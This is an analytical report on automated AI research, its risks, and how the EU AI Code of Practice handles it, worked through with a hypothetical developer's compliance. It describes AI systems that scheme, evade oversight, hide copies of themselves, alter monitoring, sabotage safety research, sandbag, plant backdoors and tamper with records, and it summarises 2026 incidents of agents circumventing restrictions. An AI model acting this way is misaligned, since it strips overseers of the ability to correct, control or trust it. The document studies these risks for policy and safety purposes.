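Salvaggio cites a study in which agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed some of the engineering but did very badly at the rest, and they kept using approaches that were clearly failing.

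This is good evidence against a sudden leap in every field at once, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks. Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, and a computer can check whether an attack worked, so a model could be dangerous without being good at open-ended research.

The objection that slow experiments and supply chains would limit the harm is stronger in biology. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* criticizes people who discuss self-improvement for often treating such frictions as secondary. Someone who wants to release a virus still has to obtain materials and make the virus work in a laboratory, and faster AI research doesn't remove those steps. But physical delays also slow defenders, often more than attackers, who can skip clinical trials and regulatory approval.

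### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Agents already produce more work than people can read. As agents take over more of the research, people could lose chances to notice problems and the expertise to fix them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. If nobody notices that one system tends to mislead its evaluators, that system could help write the training data, code and tests for the next model, which could then have the same tendency and hide it better. After several generations, people may be unable to correct the systems or shut them down.

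*What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that researchers found some unwanted traits could pass from one model to another through training data. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood".

The number of faults that build up in automated research depends heavily on how many the reviewers catch. Suppose each generation of a system inherits every fault that reviewers missed in the previous one and adds ten of its own. If reviewers find and fix 90 per cent of the faults in each generation, about one will remain after each review. If they find and fix 20 per cent, the number remaining will climb towards 40. Real faults vary in importance and some disappear by themselves, but a system that hides its faults would also reduce the share that reviewers find.

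The faults would build up even if progress did not accelerate and each generation took a year, although people would have more time to find them. Toner and colleagues likewise expect human oversight to weaken as automation increases, with competition pushing companies to automate as fast as they can. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that reduced oversight is a direct consequence of OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated plans, which would eventually leave people mostly reading the results of AI systems' experiments and the reports those systems write.

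Stix and colleagues describe a more extreme version in which an AI system schemes, meaning it secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend while appearing to cooperate. In their scenario, a company gives a system the broad goal of improving AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so the developers give it more computing power and more freedom. Then ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goal start to slow it down.

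Each time the system quietly gets around one of these obstacles, its research goes better, and training reinforces whatever led to the success. Eventually it gathers resources and evades oversight routinely. It hides copies of itself, alters the monitoring and sabotages safety research that might expose it. By the time people find out, it may be too deeply embedded in the company's computers for them to regain control.

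The incidents of 2026 make the scenario's early steps more believable, since agents got around restrictions and tampered with records. But the agents were mostly trying to complete a task or find out how it was scored. No one has shown an AI system secretly building up power over months, as the scenario requires.

Lambert doubts that a company would let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of compute unsupervised, because people will always argue over who gets it. That is probably right, but managers can control a budget without understanding the research it pays for, and they might approve a training run because a faulty AI system gave them a misleading summary.

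Another objection is that AI will speed up safety research too. Anthropic's best evidence is the April 2026 experiment in which agents tried to train a strong model using a weaker model's imperfect labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60 and the strong model could score 80 with perfect labels. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap, which would bring the score to about 65. The agents closed 97 per cent, for a score of over 79. They used about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined running time.

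That result is remarkable for the price, but the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and many safety questions can't be scored as clearly. The same agents can also work on making models more capable, so automation helps safety overall only if a company assigns enough of them to safety work.

Anthropic also considers a more hopeful possibility, in which well-aligned models find better ways to align their successors, or are wise enough to stop if they can't. This could happen, but it assumes that the models doing the work are already trustworthy, which people would find hard to check.

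### Power without the usual checks

Rivals, employees, courts or voters usually resist someone who abuses power. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that these checks work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A company could gain that advantage by keeping its best model for itself and using it to improve the next one faster than its rivals can. A few people inside the company, or a government that controls it, could then use the advantage for cyberattacks, mass persuasion or new weapons before anyone can respond.

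The usual reply is that rivals will catch up. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Several companies also have similar amounts of compute.

Rivals' ability to catch up is a strong objection at today's pace of research but a much weaker one in an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company starts four months ahead and its research doubles in speed while its rivals' does not. Four months later, it is eight months ahead, measured by today's rate of progress. If its research instead becomes ten times as fast, it is 40 months ahead. Rivals that accelerate in the same way four months later will still be four months behind, but that gap will now contain more than three years of progress at today's rate.

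Faster catching up is also risky. If several companies and the makers of open models all have the same capabilities within months, no one can dominate, but many more people can misuse those capabilities.

Automation can reduce employees' influence even without an intelligence explosion. A company that wants to do something illegal normally needs many employees to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell the press. If AI agents do most of the work, the company needs far fewer people. Anthropic expects that companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with people still setting the direction. It warns that the same productivity gain could help authoritarian governments watch whole populations or tailor manipulation to each person.

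Apollo Research's scenario for a coup begins when an executive and a few trusted researchers at an AI company get unrestricted access to its next model. They use it for company business at first, then gradually for their own ends. The model helps them write persuasive messages, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes, without the human helpers and paper trail that usually expose corporate abuse.

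If the country's armed forces rely heavily on AI, the group could take over military systems by hacking them or through loyalties secretly built into the software. It could also develop weapons in secret. Because the company makes its gains through software alone, outsiders see no unusual chip purchases or data centre construction that might warn them.

The step from controlling a company to controlling a country is the hardest to believe. A government that knew what was happening could cut off a data centre's electricity or arrest the people involved. The scenario therefore depends on secrecy, which might be difficult to maintain with thousands of people working at a leading company. It would become easier if the company replaced most of its staff with agents, or if the government already depended on the company for its own security.

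States as well as companies could attempt a power grab. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals that feared this might attack first, and a mistaken belief that an explosion had begun could be enough to start a war.

### What faster research could achieve

Supporters of faster AI research expect it to bring large benefits years or decades sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention medical cures and manufacturing that assembles products atom by atom. Anthropic hopes that more capable AI will help people run more productive clinical trials, build things faster and find new ways to cooperate. Slowing research down would therefore also do harm, because if a cure arrived five years later, people it could have saved would die in the meantime.

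The physical world would limit both these benefits and the dangers. Anthropic acknowledges that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". If skill at AI research doesn't carry over easily to other fields, Toner and colleagues expect a delay between automation inside AI companies and large effects elsewhere. That would postpone the cures, but it could also give governments time to respond.

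Anthropic thinks slowing AI development would probably be good if everyone could do it effectively, but could make the world less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

### Who accepts the argument

Many AI researchers take these dangers seriously. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that participants in 18 interviews thought automated research would amplify all other risks from AI, and participants in 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six. Two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. A larger group, mostly academics, thought it possible but were not very worried.

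Leaders at AI companies are often worried about the research they are automating. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Clark expects AI systems to take over the whole research process, leading to a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future", and calls this a reluctant view. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. A physics professor quoted in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

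The sceptics disagree with one another about how much could go wrong. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, calls the fear of recursive self-improvement an unfounded panic but accepts that misaligned behaviour could in principle spread to new models. Lambert rejects a sudden takeoff but expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan argues that AI's effects will resemble those of other technologies unless the trend breaks, and gives recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. Ball is convinced that automation is happening but unsure how much difference it will make, and wants targeted policy without "hysterics".

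Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its June warning just as it was preparing to go public. Salvaggio points out that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A claim that Claude may soon build its own successor could attract investors.

This is a good reason to discount figures that nobody outside the company can check. But it doesn't explain why university researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have signed similar warnings. It also isn't a reason to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face, which was bad publicity for OpenAI.

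Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This commitment barely constrains the company for now, because no one has a reliable way to verify a pause. Anthropic says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

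## Where the Code of Practice places this capability

Most leading AI companies have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, but not as a systemic risk itself. Signatories have to consider this ability when they look for risks, but they don't have to decide what level of it would be unacceptable. The first draft counted automated research as a systemic risk, but the drafters changed this five weeks later, explaining that capabilities are not risks in themselves.

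### What the Code is and who has signed it

The Code gives AI companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to models with systemic risk.

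Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For companies that do sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main benefits of signing are less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

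The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can enforce those duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list doesn't show how many of the 21 signed that chapter. It is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk, so several of the smaller signatories may have left it out.

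Meta declined to sign the Code. It is the only one of the four companies in METR's early 2026 study of internal agents that has not signed. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai have not signed either. The Act still applies to any models these non-signatories place on the EU market.

### Which models and risks count as systemic

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer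 to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also relies on computing power. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For ZGCM-1, the small open model with 7.4 billion parameters, this gives:

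6 × 7.4 billion parameters × 4.8 trillion tokens ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a fiftieth of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, as Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* notes.

Automated research could weaken this threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling about sixfold a year, a model that takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train today could be matched next year with only about 10^25. Faster research would shorten that time. The definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't fully solve the problem, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, which will have improved too. A model that can do much of AI research could therefore fall outside the presumption, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it.

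### A source rather than a specified risk

In the Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues distinguish systemic risks from their potential sources. Appendix 1.3 lists these sources, which include a model's capabilities, its tendencies and the conditions in which people use it. "Capabilities to automate AI research and development" is item 11 of the 14 capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1. Inclusion in the list means only that a capability might contribute to a systemic risk. Item 12, for example, is the ability to process several kinds of data, such as text and images, which few people would call a systemic risk.

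Item 10 covers capabilities to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". It makes sense to keep this separate from item 11, because a model can do AI research without improving itself, as the commercial system did when it trained a small language model for Conitzer. The Code defines neither capability, so it's unclear whether a model has the item 11 capability once it can finish a research task lasting a few days, or only once it can run a whole project. This vagueness does little harm in a list of things to consider, but it would be a serious problem in a rule that set a limit.

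Appendix 1.4 lists four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Items 10 and 11 are not among them. The closest is loss of control, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the definition, such risks may emerge from self-improvement or "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", among other things.

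The difference matters because every signatory of the safety chapter must assess all four specified risks and define measurable tiers for each, but has no such duty for sources. A signatory considers sources when it works out which other risks its model poses and when it decides how large a safety margin it needs, since a capability may improve after the assessment. It never has to determine whether a source is acceptable by itself.

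Offensive cyber capability, item 1 on the same list, is also only a source of risk. But it has a matching specified risk, so a signatory must decide how much cyber risk it will accept. Capabilities related to weapons and manipulation also have matching risks. The ability to automate AI research has only a partial match, which is loss of control.

Suppose a new model makes its developer's research five times as fast, but it follows instructions reliably and people can shut it down at any time. The developer could reasonably find the risk of losing control acceptable. It would not have to decide whether the acceleration was acceptable unless it had also identified that as a further systemic risk.

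The table shows where the three main dangers of automated research fit.

| Danger | Closest match in the Code | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities outrun defences | Weapons and cyber offence | How much an earlier model's research shortened the time to prepare |
| Faults pass to successors | Loss of control | Little, if people could no longer correct the models |
| Power escapes its usual checks | Concentration of power, an example in Appendix 1.1 | A firm duty to define measurable tiers |

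The last danger, that a few executives could use obedient AI systems to seize power, matches the Code least well because nobody would have lost control of a model. Signatories must consider concentration of power as an example when they list possible risks, but each company then judges whether its own model poses a systemic risk of this kind. Even if the model does, the company can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

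A company would also have a weak case if it argued that its agents don't create or improve models "autonomously" because people still set their tasks. Anthropic could cite its own rating, under which none of its research work was fully autonomous in the summer of 2026, but the definition gives autonomous creation as only one way in which people might lose control. The Code also requires signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith when in doubt, taking into account how likely and how severe the harm would be. A company whose staff still set every task but could no longer tell whether the work was sound should therefore count that situation under loss of control.

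There is a good case for treating research automation as a source of risk. Many of the AI researchers interviewed in 2026 expected it to amplify other risks, which is roughly what a source does. But a company could then consider the capability separately under each risk, find its contribution small every time, and never add the contributions up. Signatories must judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, which should help, but the Code doesn't prescribe how to combine the separate risks. Companies can do more than the Code requires. Anthropic's 2026 risk report, for instance, has a section on automated research.

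### How the capability combines with other factors

A source of systemic risk can create that risk alone or in combination with other factors. For AI research, the combination matters more than the capability itself. Someone who asks a chatbot how to train a language model gets only advice. If a company gives the same model tools to edit and run training code, the model can change its successor. With enough computing power, the company can run thousands of copies, which produce far more work than its reviewers can check.

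Appendix 1.3.3 lists all of these conditions, including access to tools and computing power, scalability, and the level of human oversight. It also lists vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security, which matter more for a model that can help a thief develop better models.

OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved several sources of risk, including strong cyber capabilities, a shared login and unmonitored reasoning. The agents also worked together, and Appendix 1.3.2 lists "colluding" with other AI systems among its tendencies. Removing any one of these factors might have limited or stopped the attack.

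A company can therefore reduce the risk without making its model worse at research, for example by narrowing the agents' permissions or adding reviewers. If it instead gives the same model ten times the chips and lets the model approve its own experiments, the risk rises and any earlier assessment is out of date.

Appendix 1.2 lists the characteristics of systemic risks. Three are essential and come from the Act's definition. Six more are "contributing", so a risk can be systemic without having all six. The list matters for research automation because signatories have to look for systemic risks beyond the four the Code specifies, and a company could decide that runaway acceleration is such a risk.

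Acceleration has most of the contributing characteristics:

- **High velocity.** If progress keeps speeding up, each new advance leaves less time to respond than the last.
- **Compounding or cascading.** Faster research can bring forward both cyberattacks and new weapons, and a fault in one model can pass to the next.
- **Difficult to reverse.** A company can shut down a model, but it can't recall stolen weights or make its rivals forget a better training method.
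- **Asymmetric impact.** A small group inside one company could set off the acceleration.
- **Capability-dependent.** Better models can do more of the research.

The sixth, dependence on reach, hardly applies, because a model used by only a few thousand researchers could be more dangerous in this respect than one with a billion users. Acceleration may still qualify, since the Act's definition also covers risks whose impact comes from their harmful effects.

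The essential characteristics are harder to satisfy. The risk is probably specific to high-impact capabilities, since weaker models can't do much frontier research. But it must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, and it's not obvious that a risk from research inside one company can. The best answer is that the results, and any faults the agents introduce, reach customers through the next model. This is less convincing when a model's results stay inside the company.

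### How the drafts changed

The drafters published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024. It listed six systemic risks, including the automated use of models for AI research and development, as summaries by the law firm DLA Piper and on the legal website Mondaq show. Loss of control was a separate risk. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the draft included automated research because it could greatly increase the pace of AI development and might lead to unpredictable results.

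Hugging Face published its objections on 12 December in *EU AI Act* (2024), which describes automated research as "not in itself a risk or even a hazard", and at best a risk factor for other risks. The company also thought that the list as a whole gave too much weight to remote dangers, and wanted more attention to ordinary failures at large scale, such as faulty AI-written code bringing down critical systems.

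Hugging Face is right that faster research doesn't directly hurt anyone, but neither does finding a software flaw. The drafters kept cyber offence on the list by naming the harm it could lead to, large-scale attacks. They could have similarly described the risk from faster research as AI progress too fast for governments and companies to prepare for.

The drafters removed automated research as a separate risk in the second draft, published on 19 December. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists it as an example under a broader risk called "loss of human oversight", and again among the capabilities to consider when analysing risks. The drafters said they had "clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves". They also noted that many of these capabilities have beneficial uses, and that a model can have them without posing a systemic risk.

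This is close to Hugging Face's argument, but the similarity doesn't show that Hugging Face caused the change. The drafters had received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), and other respondents may have made the same point.

The second draft required companies to define tiers for every systemic risk they identified. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made tiers mandatory only for the selected risks on its main list, after stakeholders objected that tiers might not suit the others. This made it more important to be on the list. The third draft also gave a sample tier for loss of control, in which a model sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and planting backdoors. The drafters did not endorse the example's content,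 but it shows that they saw sabotage by research agents as a loss-of-control problem. The final text has no sample tiers.

Like automated research, large-scale discrimination was dropped from the list. It appeared in the first two drafts but is not among the final four risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, criticises the third draft for leaving discrimination and privacy out of its main list, although the Act mentions both. Hugging Face had considered discrimination better grounded than most of the other risks, so dropping it moved the list even further from what Hugging Face had wanted.

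The final Code also dropped the concern about speed from its main list. The second draft still warned, under loss of human oversight, that models could "greatly accelerate AI research and development". The final definition of loss of control covers AI systems that create or improve other AI systems, but doesn't mention how fast they do it. The Code now includes speed only as a general characteristic of systemic risks.

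The drafters made the main change in December 2024, when AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code and nobody had reported agents leading a quarter of a company's research. Far fewer tests of research ability existed then. In the second draft, one criterion for listing a risk was whether developers could meaningfully assess it, and automated research would meet that criterion better today. The AI Office can encourage updates to the Code as the technology advances, so the capability's place on the list could change again.

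## What the Code requires of a company whose model can do AI research

A company that follows the Code's safety chapter must describe how its model takes part in AI research, assess the systemic risks, and go ahead only if it finds them acceptable. The company sets most of the limits itself. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that they had reached one of their own thresholds for automated research. Both thresholds depend so much on judgement that they would probably need further tests to count as measurable tiers under the Code.

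Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model, Alder-4, that can do research projects that would take a skilled person a week. Given a question, such as which mix of data to use, it writes the code, runs the experiments and reports the result. Alder runs 5,000 copies on its own research and wants to sell access to the model in the EU. People still choose the projects and approve the results before Alder uses them in its next model, Alder-5.

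### The Framework

Alder first needs a Framework, the document in which it explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. The Code requires Alder to approve the Framework within four weeks of telling the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and to have it ready at least two weeks before release.

In the Framework, Alder has to name trigger points at which it will run lighter tests between full assessments. It could choose an amount of training compute or the day its agents get permission to start training runs. A trigger based on permissions would be especially useful for research agents.

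Alder must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Suppose that would take 12 months at the old pace. If Alder-4 doubles the pace of research, the forecast falls to six months. So Alder has to account for the acceleration in its planning, even if it never treats acceleration as a risk in itself.

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

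Under Measure 2.1, Alder must include the four specified risks, such as loss of control, whatever it thinks of them. It must also look for others by listing the risks the model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, examining the nature and sources of each, and deciding which are systemic.

The ability to automate research is one of these sources. Alder might write that this ability contributes to loss of control, because thousands of copies of the model can edit training code and reviewers read only a small part of their work. It might then ask whether faster AI progress is a separate systemic risk.

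Alder can decide that it isn't, but it has to describe in its Model Report how it identified risks, so the AI Office can question the decision. The argument that acceleration hasn't hurt anyone yet would be weak, because under the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, companies should extrapolate from current research trends when they identify risks.

Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for each identified risk. It is one sentence long and leaves their number and detail to the company. For loss of control, Alder might write this:

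*Alder-4 builds practice tasks for training Alder-5. Some of its scoring programs give full marks to work that only looks correct. Reviewers check one program in twenty and miss the faulty ones. Alder-5 learns to produce convincing but faulty work, including faulty safety tests. When Alder-6 is in training, staff rely on those tests and can no longer tell whether their models follow instructions.*

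A scenario this specific is much more useful than "the model escapes human control" because Alder can work out from it what to measure. For example, Alder can count how many of the scoring programs are faulty, and plant some faults of its own to see how many the reviewers catch.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

Alder has to collect general information under Measure 3.1, which could include forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and compute use. Under Measure 3.2, it also has to test the model itself. The test conditions in Appendix 3 suit research agents fairly well. The tests have to match how Alder expects people to use the model, so it should test Alder-4 with the tools its own researchers have built. It also has to guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

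The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. That is a short time to evaluate a model that does week-long projects. Alder can run many projects at once, but people need time to judge the results, and the value of some research ideas becomes clear only in a much larger training run.

Suppose Alder-4 completes 24 of 40 test projects. Its success rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 75 per cent. That is enough to show that the model is useful for research.

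Showing that the model is safe is much harder. If Alder finds no sabotage in the 40 projects, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, Alder would need about 3,000 projects with no sabotage, and reviewers who would have noticed any. Even at 0.1 per cent, 5,000 copies that each finish a project a week would sabotage five projects a week.

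Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to a model already judged safe or Alder searches early and can't find any. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. This doesn't prove a breach of the Code, which requires outside tests for each systemic risk. Under the Code, loss of control is a systemic risk and self-improvement is only one possible cause of it, so the sandbagging tests could count as outside tests for loss of control.

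Alder then has to model how the harm might happen (Measure 3.3) and estimate its probability and severity (Measure 3.4). For the scenario above, it might put the yearly chance that Alder-4 introduces a serious fault into its successor at 5 per cent, the chance that reviewers miss the fault at 20 per cent, and the chance that the fault then leads to a loss of control at 10 per cent:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent a year

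If each of the three guesses could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 0.004 to 2.7 per cent. The Code also allows a rating in words, such as "moderate". That might be a more honest way for a company to report its uncertainty, but the AI Office would find it harder to see which guess the conclusion depends on.

### Setting tiers and deciding whether to proceed

Measure 4.1 requires Alder to decide what level of each risk it will accept. For the specified risks it must define tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers have to be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The Framework also has to outline the safeguards that each tier would require. Alder's tiers for loss of control might look like this:

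| Tier | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finishes half of the research projects that take a person one day | Automatic monitoring, and human approval of results |
| 2 | Finishes half of the projects that take one week | Also expert review of every change to training code and data |
| 3 | Finishes half of the projects that take four weeks, or hides a planted fault from expert reviewers in a quarter of trials | Also no part in building or testing other models until outside evaluators approve the controls |

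Alder-4 finishes half of the projects that take 1.5 weeks, so it has reached tier 2. But Alder must add a safety margin for improvements after the test, errors in the test itself and safeguards that might fail. Suppose it expects better tools and further training to double the length of project that Alder-4 can handle. It adds another 50 per cent in case the tests missed some of the model's ability:

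1.5 weeks × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5 weeks

With a 50 per cent margin, Alder has to treat the model as if it had reached tier 3. If it had added 20 per cent instead, the result would have been 3.6 weeks and the model would have stayed in tier 2. The Code requires Alder to add an "appropriate" margin and explain it, but sets no figure, so a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose a small margin.

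Under Measure 4.2, Alder may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects that it soon won't, it has to act before proceeding, for example by delaying the release, restricting access or adding safeguards. It then has to repeat the assessment. In this example, Alder would take Alder-4 off all work on Alder-5 until outside evaluators had approved its controls.

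The Code is strict in one respect, because it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Anthropic's policy used to be similar. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. A company that signs the Code can't make that distinction, but it can write lenient criteria from the start.

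### Adding safeguards

Many of the safeguards the Code suggests under Commitment 5 deal with customers, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to vetted users. Refusals are of little use when Alder itself wants the model to do research. Other suggestions fit better, including filtering training data, monitoring what the model writes, and protecting safeguards against a model that tries to subvert them. Alder has to describe what each safeguard does and what its limitations are.

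Commitment 6, on security, requires Alder to write a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. The Code's definition of "insider threats" covers hostile operations by people, AI models and AI systems with access to sensitive resources. Its examples include a disgruntled employee, senior management and a model that copies itself out of the company. So Alder has to plan for sabotage by its own AI agents and for an executive misusing them.

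Appendix 4 lists the security measures. Those most relevant to research agents are:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the model's weights
- encryption of the weights, and alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
- isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself
- checks of training data for signs of tampering
- regular attempts by testers to break in

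Alder can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, if it explains why.

Some measures on the list suit human staff better than AI agents. Alder has to run background checks on employees who can reach unreleased weights, and limit the number of people with less protected access to them. An agent has no employment history to check, and thousands of copies of Alder-4 could easily outnumber the people with access. The Code also requires Alder to authorise only the software that needs to reach the weights, so Alder should apply the same limit to agents.

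The Code protects research results less strongly than weights, since most of its detailed measures don't cover records such as Alder's list of failed experiments. The most capable outside attacker it describes is a group of about ten professionals with a budget of €1 million. A company must also consider "other expected threat actors", which probably include states if its model can do AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions states explicitly. Its recommendations for the industry call for a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

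### What the AI Office learns from the Model Report

Alder must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete it. The report contains the test results, the reasons for accepting the risk, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

Three passages directly concern automated research. Under Measure 7.1, Alder has to describe how people have used the model and will use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Alder might write that Alder-4 builds most of the practice tasks for Alder-5, reviews code written by other agents and runs the first round of safety tests. The AI Office would then learn that the same model does the work and checks it, which is a serious weakness.

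The Code doesn't require numbers, so Alder could also write only that it uses the model "extensively". The AI Office could reasonably want more, since Anthropic has already published figures on how much of its research is led by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

Under Measure 7.3, Alder has to outline how it will develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and how later models may differ in ability and behaviour. It also has to describe any new safeguards it plans for that period. If Alder expects Alder-5 to choose its own research projects, the AI Office would learn about it in advance from this outline. Alder may change its plans later, and the AI Office has to keep the information confidential.

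Under Measure 7.5, Alder has to report developments that change the wider risks from AI. The measure's examples include reasoning that people find harder to read and a new design that makes models much more efficient. If Alder-4 discovered a way to train models with half the compute, Alder would probably have to report it.

These duties continue after release. Measure 7.6 requires an update when something seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the risk, for example if the model gets new tools, more inference compute or a different use. If Alder went from 5,000 copies to 50,000 and let them start training runs without approval, it would struggle to argue that its original assessment still held. A company has to finish the update before it releases a changed model. If the change affects only the company's own use of the model, the deadline is the much less precise "within a reasonable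 amount of time".

Companies must also update the reports on their most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a better model will replace the current one within a month. When research is accelerating, the triggers for earlier updates matter more than the six-month limit.

### Who is responsible, and what happens after an incident

Commitment 8 requires Alder to decide who manages the risk and who checks that work. Under the arrangement the Code presumes sufficient, the head of research might manage the risks, a chief risk officer with no responsibility for research or products monitors them, and a board committee oversees both. This separation is useful because the head of research would want the agents to keep working.

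The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Monitoring the agents requires chips that researchers would like to use for experiments. If Alder increased the number of agents tenfold and left the monitoring budget unchanged, its board should ask why.

Commitment 9 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the time a company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it:

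| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send further reports at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must send a final report that explains the cause, including any safeguards that failed. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline.

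The deadlines work less well for sabotage inside a company. Suppose Alder finds that its agents planted a backdoor in the training code for Alder-5, and removes it before anyone is harmred. This is probably a near miss, meaning it could have become a serious incident but didn't. Alder might have to update its Model Report or review its Framework, but Commitment 9 sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. The AI Office could therefore learn too late about the events in automated research that give the best warning.

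### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies have thresholds for AI research that go beyond the Code's list of specified risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, as does Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). Anthropic has one threshold that its models can reach in either of two ways.

| Threshold | What would meet it | What the company plans to do |
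|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model that helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Deploy it only when safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Also require sufficient safeguards during development |
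| Anthropic, replacement | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Keep fuller records, expand security research and alignment tests, and publish externally reviewed risk reports |
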